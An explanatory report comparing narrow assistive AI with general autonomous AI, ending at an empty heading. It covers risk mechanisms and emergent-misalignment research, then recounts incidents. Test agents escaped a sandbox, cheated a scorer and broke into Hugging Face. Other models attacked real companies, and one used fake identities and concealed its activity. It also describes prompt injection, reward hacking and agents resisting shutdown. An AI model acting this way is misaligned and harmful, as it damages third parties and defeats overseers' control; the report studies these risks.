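# Narrow assistive AI and general autonomous AI: comparative risk and near-term feasibility

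## What is being compared

Narrow assistive AI helps a person with one kind of work and leaves the consequential step to that person. A typical example is software that marks suspicious spots on a chest scan for a radiologist. General autonomous AI can carry out tasks in many unrelated fields, over many steps, without a person approving each one. Some researchers, economists and campaigners argue that developers should focus on narrow assistive AI, which they consider safer and achievable sooner. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an early form of this idea in 2012.

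The argument usually arrives in one piece. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Narrow assistive systems pose less risk than general autonomous ones.
2. They are easier to build.
3. Organisations can put them to use sooner.
4. They deliver most of the benefit that people want from AI.
5. Therefore developers, buyers and governments should prefer them.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes one of the fullest recent cases for narrow AI tools in *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, someone could probably devise a score and train a narrow system to outscore people. The chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, adds that users have barely begun to exploit existing systems and that AI tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". It gives "a clear...maybe" on whether people can manage such tools safely.

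Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give a different argument for the risk premise in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They reviewed agent products and research one value at a time (accuracy, privacy, safety and so on) and concluded that risks to people grow as users cede control. This conclusion is about autonomy, so it gives no direct reason to prefer a narrow system to a general one.

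One premise can also fail while the others hold. A system that is easy to build may go unused because nobody trusts it. "Prefer" can mean different things, too. A hospital may prefer one software product to another, whereas Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that developers may use, so that nobody builds the most powerful general systems. A ban gives up any benefit that only those systems could bring, so it depends much more on the fourth premise than a purchasing decision does.

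### How the systems work

A model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. In Aguirre's example of image recognition, the network outputs a probability for each possible label and receives a score based on the probability it gave the correct one. Training adjusts the weights slightly to improve that score, and repeats this a huge number of times. Language models are trained the same way to predict the next fragment of text. Because text covers so much of what people do, a network that predicts it well acquires many skills that nobody set as a target.

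In reinforcement learning, a system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. Training changes the system to raise its total reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, take this definition from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself with winning as the goal. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful and better at reasoning.

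On its own, a model only produces output. A tool call lets software act on that output. The model writes a request in a fixed format, naming a function (such as one that looks up a ticket) and its inputs, and ordinary software executes the request. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop built on tool calls. At each turn the model either calls a tool or replies to the user, and the software adds each tool's result to the text the model works from next.

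An AI agent is a model, connected to software tools, that plans and takes several steps towards a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of competing definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

### Scope and supervision are separate scales

AI systems differ in scope and in how people supervise them. A narrow system works in one domain or on one kind of task, while a general system handles tasks in many unrelated domains without anyone rebuilding it for each. With an assistive system, a person reviews the output or acts on it before anything consequential happens. An autonomous system chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Products exist in all four combinations of scope and supervision.

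| | Assistive | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Radiology software that marks suspected findings for a doctor | An auction-bidding bot; a Waymo robotaxi |
| **General** | ChatGPT answering questions | A coding agent such as Claude Code, running unattended |

The robotaxi is the useful one to keep in mind, since it drives through city traffic without a human driver and can do nothing else. At the general, autonomous end, a user quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started a coding agent at 10 p.m., left it running until 5 a.m. and found three finished code changes waiting in the morning. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

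Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems from 0 to 5 for autonomy and generality. Waymo got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, AlphaGo got 3 and 1, ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools got 3 on both. The most autonomous system was not the most general, though these scores are two scholars' judgements about systems that are now old. Autonomy and generality may still be linked. *Defining AI Agents* describes a well-known scheme by Morris and colleagues in which levels of autonomy rise with levels of generality, on the idea that more capable general systems make more autonomy possible.

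Both scales are matters of degree. Engineers have graded automation for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It uses the same agent and tools to illustrate every level, with the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is the operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports while the user does the research. When the user is the observer, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its activity log or shut it off.

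Autonomy is partly a design decision, which a developer can change without altering the model. An agent with more powerful tools can also be less autonomous. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that has only a calculator but runs calculations in the background all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask the user what to do.

Feng and colleagues' approver level doesn't fit neatly into the split between assistive and autonomous AI. An agent at that level works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off. It is autonomous in that it takes most steps without approval, but it sounds assistive because a person still signs off on the consequential ones. This arrangement depends on the agent recognising consequential actions, which Feng and colleagues say may be hard to do reliably.

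### Capability as a third scale

Aguirre describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He separates generality from intelligence because systems with the same scope, such as a chess program for children and AlphaGo, can differ greatly in strength. He takes AGI, which usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", to mean "autonomous general intelligence", and he sees the serious danger in systems that rank high on all three properties.

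Keep The Future Human uses the term Tool AI for the kind of AI it considers acceptable, which stays under human control and does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Its least worrying examples are an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable; a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor very capable; and AlphaGo, which is highly capable but narrow and easy to control. It describes systems with two of the properties as riskier and says they need major efforts to manage. Tool AI can still hurt people, but it is compared to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

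Tool AI is a much wider category than the narrow, assistive cell of the table. It includes general chatbots at human level, and even composite systems that are both highly general and highly capable, if people keep strict control of them. Evidence that Tool AI could meet most human needs is therefore weaker evidence that *narrow* tools could.

Aguirre also disagrees with Mitchell's group about how much narrowing a system reduces risk, though neither presents this as a dispute with the other. If the danger comes from combining capability, autonomy and generality, as Aguirre holds, then taking away any one of the three removes the worst of it, and a capable, autonomous system is tolerable as long as its scope stays small. If risk rises with autonomy itself, as Mitchell's group holds, a small scope doesn't reduce that part of the risk, and the remedy is to keep a person in control.

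The usual comparison cannot settle this. It sets opposite corners of the table against each other, the radiology aid against the unattended coding agent, and those two differ in scope, in supervision and generally in capability. If the coding agent does more damage, nobody can tell from that fact which property was responsible. A fairer test changes one thing at a time. Claude Code comes close to providing one for supervision. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, the default used to be that the user approved every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would run with an automated check in place of those approvals. The same model with the same tools moves from one column of the table to the other when a setting changes. (Even here, the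 automated check is a second change.)

The comparison should also hold constant how much each system can affect, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. They grade it by the agent's powers and by whether its environment is simulated, mediated (it can reach the outside world only through people) or physical. An agent with limited powers in the physical world scores 3 out of 5, the same as an agent with moderate powers that has to work through people. AlphaGo scores 1 and Waymo 4. A medical AI that suggests diagnoses to a physician and one that administers treatment through connected devices could work in the same narrow field but would need different regulation.

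### Two ways of being narrow

An AI system can be narrow because of its training or because of restrictions on its use. A specialised model, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, has learned only one domain. A restricted application uses a general model but limits its inputs, tools and permitted actions to one job. For example, the airline agent that Hong and colleagues discuss can look up tickets and issue refunds, but it cannot access the internet or run arbitrary code.

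A narrow AI system and a restricted application of a general model may look alike from outside, but they differ in predictability, which matters for the risk premise. Aguirre defines narrow AI by its predictability. A chess program may play a move that no one foresaw, but it will only play chess. General-purpose systems can be unpredictable in their results, their kinds of behaviour and their range of application. A restricted application still has a general model at its core, so its predictability has to come from the restrictions.

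The limits on narrow agents vary in quality. Hong and colleagues cite an airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken. The rule against this appeared only in the model's instructions, and the surrounding software did not enforce it. They also see an advantage in small scope, because engineers can write down what an agent must never do when it has a bounded task and a short list of tools, which nobody can do for an agent with an open-ended job.

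The distinction also complicates the premise about building. A team can train a specialised model without any general system, but it can restrict a general model only if somebody has already built one. The ease of making restricted products is therefore no evidence that society could have them without general AI. Advocates often add that the narrow system will do routine work, meaning work that follows a stable procedure and whose result someone can check against a clear standard. Economists have theories of why such work is easier to automate, but routineness is a property of the job, not of the system doing it. A general agent can do routine work, and AlphaFold, a narrow system, does a job that was never routine for the people who used to do it.

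### Three meanings of "feasible"

Calling a kind of AI feasible can mean that someone can build it, either because a working example exists or because known methods would produce one. It can mean that the system is reliable enough, given the harm a failure would do. Or it can mean that using the system is worth more to the buyer than the combined cost of the model, integration, checking and mistakes.

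Customer-service agents easily pass the building test but do worse on reliability. Hong and colleagues ran such agents on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that moving from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. That is a big improvement, but few companies would accept a 20% rate from a system that can spend their money. Both models are now well behind the best available, but the agents tested were narrow systems, the kind that is supposed to be feasible.

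Something similar happens with general agents. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, as nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. This is good evidence that the agent can do five-hour jobs, but a 50% success rate gives little reason to leave it unsupervised. In actual use of Claude Code, only about one in a thousand stretches of work ran longer than roughly 42 minutes before the agent stopped. Anthropic cautions against comparing the two numbers directly, since one measures how long the task would take a person and the other how long the machine runs, but it concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

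Whether a system pays for itself depends partly on the cost of the reviewer's time. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode, users ship about 25% more code changes. This is a vendor's figure, and the teams that switched may already have been faster, but it suggests that human review has a cost that enthusiasts for assistive tools tend to overlook. The claim that narrow assistive systems are easier to build depends only on the first meaning of feasible, while the claim that organisations can use them sooner depends on all three.

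### Two hard cases

An assistive system is one whose output a person reviews. A coding assistant that asks permission before every command is assistive by its settings, but it is autonomous in practice if its user clicks "approve" every time without reading. Feng and colleagues call this habit "meaningless rubber stamping", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people fall into it through approval fatigue, as constant requests wear down their attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can produce the same result even when the user reads each request.

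Such users exist. Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that alone is weak evidence because most commands are harmless. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt was altered to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact rate deserves some caution, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for its new default. The software developer Simon Willison, writing independently, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and pointed out that the automated check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

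Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but only 3% of its permission prompts. The same product can get real supervision when it proposes a plan and almost none when it asks to run a command a few minutes later. Whether a system counts as assistive therefore depends on how people use it and can't be determined from its features alone.

An agent that moves meetings around all day without asking anyone, and does nothing else, is autonomous but narrow, and it does not seem very dangerous. Companies already sell agents that organise meetings. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents for autonomy and for risk, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for a user who had requested them averaged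 3.2 and 4.4. The ratings are a model's estimates, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, but the order of the risk ratings is believable, because a mistaken reminder only annoys people and a leak of medical records cannot be undone.

The harder question about the meeting agent is what limits it to meetings. If its only tool moves calendar entries, the worst it can do is disrupt a calendar, though that might be quite serious in a hospital. If it is a general model with full access to somebody's email account and an instruction to deal only with meetings, the limit is a sentence in a prompt, like the airline's rule about flights already taken. That kind of agent belongs in the general, autonomous cell, even if the company sells it as a scheduling assistant.

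## Why limits on scope and autonomy should reduce risk

A scheduling agent that can only move calendar entries might be safer than one with full access to somebody's email account for several reasons. It has fewer ways to do damage. Engineers can write down what it must not do and test whether it complies. A person may have time to stop a bad action. A system without long-range goals also has less reason to resist correction. Different authors defend these mechanisms, and a system can benefit from one without the others.

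### Fewer permitted actions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars": affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (favouring some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would remove most of that risk. Their extreme example of lacking affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

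The same reasoning covers ordinary mistakes. Hong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 300 tasks in an electronic medical-records system, in an experiment that changed little except the agent's tools. The agent had either two generic tools, with which it composed its own web requests, or eight tools that each handled one kind of request. With the eight narrower tools, the share of runs that broke at least one safety rule fell from 39% to 23%, and on 50 further tasks designed to provoke violations it fell from 78% to 62%. Task success also fell, from 64% to 59%. Language models generated the rules, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures, but almost a quarter of ordinary runs still broke a rule when narrower tools were the only safeguard added.

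A list of tools is a poor guide to what a system can bring about, which is the weak point of limiting its tools. Bengio and colleagues note that even a system confined to an isolated computer can act through the people who talk to it. Hackers do serious damage over the internet, and the head of an organisation could do the whole job remotely, so limiting an AI to the internet is less strict than it may sound. Tools that are harmless separately can also do harm together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. A coding agent needs to be able to read and publish, and the harm came from combining the two.

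### A job small enough to specify

Doshi and colleagues show the problem, and a possible solution, with a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts after each change to a calendar. Its three tools list events, update an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day. The appointment clashes with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. The user agrees, and the agent emails colleagues about the change and reveals the reason, without any attacker being involved.

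Doshi and colleagues set requirements for a calendar agent using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that engineers use in aviation. The engineers list everyone the system affects, ask what each of them values, turn each value into a possible loss and look for behaviour that would cause it. The user values privacy, so notification emails must contain only the essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it. The other attendees value timely news, so the agent must promptly tell all of them about a change. More obvious fixes, such as telling the agent to respect privacy or having a second model read its outgoing emails, leave a model to work out from the title of an appointment what counts as sensitive.

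A model would still have to interpret those sentences. The next step turns them into specifications that ordinary software can check:

- All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, and so is anything derived from them. No call to the email tool may contain data that is private to the recipient.
- One email to each attendee must directly follow every call that updates an event.

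The first rule works without mentioning illness. Bob is not attending the clinic appointment, so the rule prohibits sharing anything about it with him, whether or not a model would have recognised the appointment as embarrassing.

Software outside the agent intercepts each tool call before it runs. Depending on the rule, it blocks the call, requires it, lets it through or asks the user. A cautious developer could forbid all emails once the agent has listed the calendar, while a more permissive one could hide unrelated events from the model before it writes anything. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of this design, and an automated search found leaks only when the rules were absent. They have not yet shown the same for a working product. The method also depends on tools labelling data correctly, because the rule will let a private event through if a tool marks it as public.

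A general agent lacks such a rule because the rule depends on facts about the job. The calendar agent has one outlet for information, and the attendee list determines who may know what. An assistant that also browses the web, edits files and fills in forms has many outlets and no attendee list. It may need to give a diagnosis to an insurer but withhold it from an employer. Somebody could write a precise rule for either task, but could hardly write one for every task in advance.

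Hong and colleagues found this pattern in a review of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules for the agent's conduct across tasks, whereas five of the 25 for domain-specific agents did. Some benchmarks required the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. A small scope makes precise rules possible, but the other 20 domain-specific benchmarks still lacked them.

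Hong and colleagues judged that conventional software could enforce 93 of 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and the medical-records agent, mostly with simple checks. The share was 17 of 18 for the car but only 34 of 57 for medical records. The requirements it could not enforce concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. The checks did not make the agents less useful. The in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, possibly because the agent received an explanation when a call was blocked and tried something else.

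*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint on policing not yet peer reviewed, makes a related argument about testing. To build a face-matching system, a team must define the task, collect labelled examples and measure errors. By the time the system works, the team can state its error rate and compare it across ethnic groups. A police force that prompts a general model to summarise witness statements gets a tool without doing any of this work, and has no agreed standard for judging whether a summary is correct.

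Relins and Birks therefore propose that public bodies should choose a narrow tool where one can address the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. They expect that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, and they want agencies to document this before turning to a general system. They would also pause operational use of general models in policing until researchers can evaluate them for particular police tasks.

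Relins and Birks consider narrow systems hard to build and count this as a safety advantage, because slow, expensive projects give regulators time to keep up. Anyone who argues that narrow systems are easier to build cannot also claim this advantage. Relins and Birks also concede that the record of narrow AI in criminal justice shows that its safety is not guaranteed, so a testable system may still be a bad one.

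Relins and Birks argue that a system should be classified by its underlying model, "not the wrapper", so a police tool built on a general model counts as general however small its task. Doshi's and Hong's groups are more optimistic about limiting systems to small tasks, although the agents they want to secure also run on general language models. Both sides can be right about their own examples. Software can stop an agent from cancelling the wrong ticket because a cancellation is a discrete action with fields to check. It can't catch a misleading summary of a witness statement in the same way, because the summary is only text and has no such fields. Restrictions on a general model therefore work better on its actions than on its advice, which makes them less effective for assistive systems, since these mostly produce advice.

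### A person who can stop a bad action

Mitchell and colleagues base their case for human control on a five-level scale, in which the model takes over a decision that a person used to make with each step up. At the lowest level, a program displays the model's output, which has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool's inputs. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop, and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

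Models make errors at every level of autonomy, but the consequences grow as autonomy increases. A model making a single tool call may choose the wrong tool, while an error early in a long task can lead to further errors. As an illustration, suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It would complete 20 steps without a mistake about 67% of the time. If a person caught and corrected half of the errors as they occurred, it would finish with no uncorrected errors about 82% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, which would also raise the success rate.

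Mitchell and colleagues reasoned from claims in product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles rather than measuring these effects, so their conclusion is an informed judgement. They also allow that benefits can rise with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can give more help. The scale does not measure supervision, so a coding assistant that writes its own code belongs near the top even if its user can veto every command before it runs.

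This mechanism depends on whether the person who holds the veto sees the relevant information in time and is willing to refuse. In the calendar example, the user approved moving a meeting but never saw the email whose wording caused the harm. Doshi and colleagues would require confirmation only for decisions that could cause an actual loss and let software settle the rest, partly because of approval fatigue.

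### Less reason to resist correction

The last mechanism matters mainly for systems more capable than a calendar agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody programmed it to, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off. Acquiring influence and resources also helps with most goals. An agent weaker than the people in charge of it would also have a reason to hide its aims until it could act on them.

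Bengio and colleagues suggest shortening the horizon over which an agent can plan. Disabling an off switch, for example, takes effort now and helps the agent only later, so a system that considers only the next few steps gains little from trying. They also suggest narrowing an agent's knowledge, either by training it on limited data for one task or by distilling it from a general model, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A self-driving car pursues a goal, but it has no knowledge of computer security or office politics that it could use to defend that goal against its owners.

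They write that narrowness cannot entirely remove the risks of agency, but that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if their capabilities are limited enough. They add that several narrow AIs could still collude.

The argument that limits reduce risk is much weaker when a general model is restricted to a narrow application, because the restriction limits the actions the model can take but not its planning ability or knowledge. A general model that a company uses only for refunds may be able to plan well beyond a refund, and it was trained on a great deal of text about how companies replace their software.

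A distilled model could inherit tendencies that nobody can see in its training data, even if it is built for a narrow task. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned a model to misbehave and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and found that training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misbehave.

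### Acemoglu's case for domain-specific applications

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, recommends narrow applications for a different reason. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times in October 2026, he argues that AI companies train one general model on many narrow measures, such as user approval, completed tasks and test scores. Each round of reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the whole model. The model may learn to raise its score by exploiting peculiarities of the measure, a kind of overfitting, and this may distort its behaviour elsewhere. Acemoglu attributes cheating, flattery and overconfidence to this training, along with this year's break-ins by AI agents.

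Acemoglu recommends simpler measures and applications for particular domains, each with its own calibrated targets. He reasons that if a company optimises a model for legal work and people use it only for that, its efforts to meet legal targets shouldn't cause wider problems. He calls the underlying diagnosis a suspicion, since the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. He also sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control, so he rejects much of the worry that led Bengio's group to a similar position on narrow systems.

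The remedy doesn't fully address the problem. Acemoglu thinks it more realistic to build applications that use some of a general model's abilities than to train a separate model for each domain. Such an application would still run on the weights that those measures have distorted. It would usefully limit where the distortion could do harm, but it would not correct how the model is steered.

### When narrow training has broad effects

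In 2025, Betley and colleagues found evidence that training a general model for one narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset, in this case 6,000 programming requests with answers that had security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a goal of taking over the world, neither of which appeared in the training data. They called this "emergent misalignment".

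The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% on eight questions that Betley's group picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training data contained secure code, or when it presented the insecure code as educational, so the flaws in the code were not enough on their own to cause it.

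Narrow training on subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance, and each field produced broad misalignment. Training on good advice in the same fields did not have this effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

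These OpenAI researchers also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong answers. This is closer to the process that worries Acemoglu, although no company sets out to reward bad advice. In their most realistic test, they studied models that had learned to game the scoring of real coding tasks. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, which partly supports Acemoglu's suspicion.

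*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing explanations, and says that the question remains open:

- Fine-tuning strengthens a malicious "persona" that the model already contains.
- The model picks up the intention or context that the data implies, such as a programmer who slips flaws into people's code.
- The cause is in the training process itself.

The persona explanation has direct experimental support. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They found a feature they labelled a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that other researchers have found similar internal directions across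 separately fine-tuned models, but this leaves open whether the same components are responsible. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the generalisation is really "emergent" relative to the model before fine-tuning.

Later replications make the effect look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code and compared it with a version trained on secure code. Only two models showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Only one gave misaligned answers at a significant rate, about 18%, and the researchers attribute the others' resistance to the ordinary chat data in the training mix.

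Better training practice may prevent much of the problem. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before the misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of the skill. However, when Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. The two results may be compatible, because a run that stops early has usually learned a little less.

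It is less clear how well the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment completely with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) saw a similarly quick recovery but traced most of it to differences in response length, and once it had corrected for length, the models could become misaligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three mitigations in production use made the bad behaviour rarer, but particular triggers, including entirely harmless prompts, could still produce it.

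These experiments show that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour more broadly. They mostly used deliberately bad data, so they don't show that a law firm will corrupt a model by training it on sound contracts. The results support Acemoglu's diagnosis more than his remedy. He assumes that optimising a model for legal work and using it only for legal work would contain the problem, but bad legal advice was one of the datasets that caused broad misalignment. If his remedy works for a general model, it must work mainly by restricting how the model is used.

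### Which systems each mechanism protects

How much protection a system gets depends on whether it is narrow by training or by restriction.

| Mechanism | Specialised model | Restricted application |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permitted actions | Strong where its outputs have only one use | Strong where outside software enforces the limits; weak where only a prompt does |
| Specification and testing | Strong, because developers can measure errors on a fixed task | Good for actions, poor for open-ended text |
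| A person can stop a bad action | Only if somebody reviews the output | Only if somebody reviews the output |
| Less reason to resist correction | Plausible, because the model lacks the knowledge to plan resistance | Little, because the general model keeps its knowledge and planning ability |

Emergent misalignment is probably also less of a risk for a model trained only on a narrow domain than for a language model restricted to a narrow job. A model that has only learned protein structures presumably has no malicious persona for bad training data to strengthen, though this is an inference, since the experiments all used language models. A restricted application does contain a language model, so it is vulnerable, and its users will be exposed to any change in behaviour that appears within the permitted job.

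Neither kind of narrowness provides human review, as the robotaxi shows. Nor does either kind prevent a system from doing its own job badly. A face-matching system, for example, can identify the wrong suspect while working entirely within its limits.

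## Harm recorded from autonomous agents and from narrower tools

General AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations in 2026, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. Narrow systems and chatbots have a longer record of harm. Government offices caused some of the worst harm by using fairly simple software to decide who owed them money.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested several models in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without general internet access. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards used in its commercial products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

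The agents got around the isolation. They set up a message board inside a shared software service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat and that 700 joined the attack. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5%.

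The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Tampering would have been much worse because it could have affected everyone who downloaded them. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says customer data was not affected.

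None of this improved the agents' scores. Within hours of opening the message board, they had found a general way to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks. They then read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, but the agents spent days on the attack. Their most common reason for joining it was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

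Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left without taking part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but treated a different agent's post of "GO" as authorisation and went ahead.

The models ran without the instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT. OpenAI later estimated that adding these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR and Redwood did not examine these safeguards.

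Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board.

### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a simulated machine to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access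 because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the test environment. The models treated real companies as part of the exercise.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
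- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further in. Early in the run it had noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it decided that the environment was staged, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
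- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic ran these tests without its usual misuse filters and monitoring, although the models had been through safety training. It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the company had found a fourth case.

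The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

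In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it says several attempts came close to causing harm and were stopped by human vigilance rather than any reliable technical barrier. A mistake in their instructions led some agents to believe wrongly that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but this can't fully explain the behavior, since agents with correct instructions also behaved this way.

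In a follow-up simulation study, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Cases in October and November

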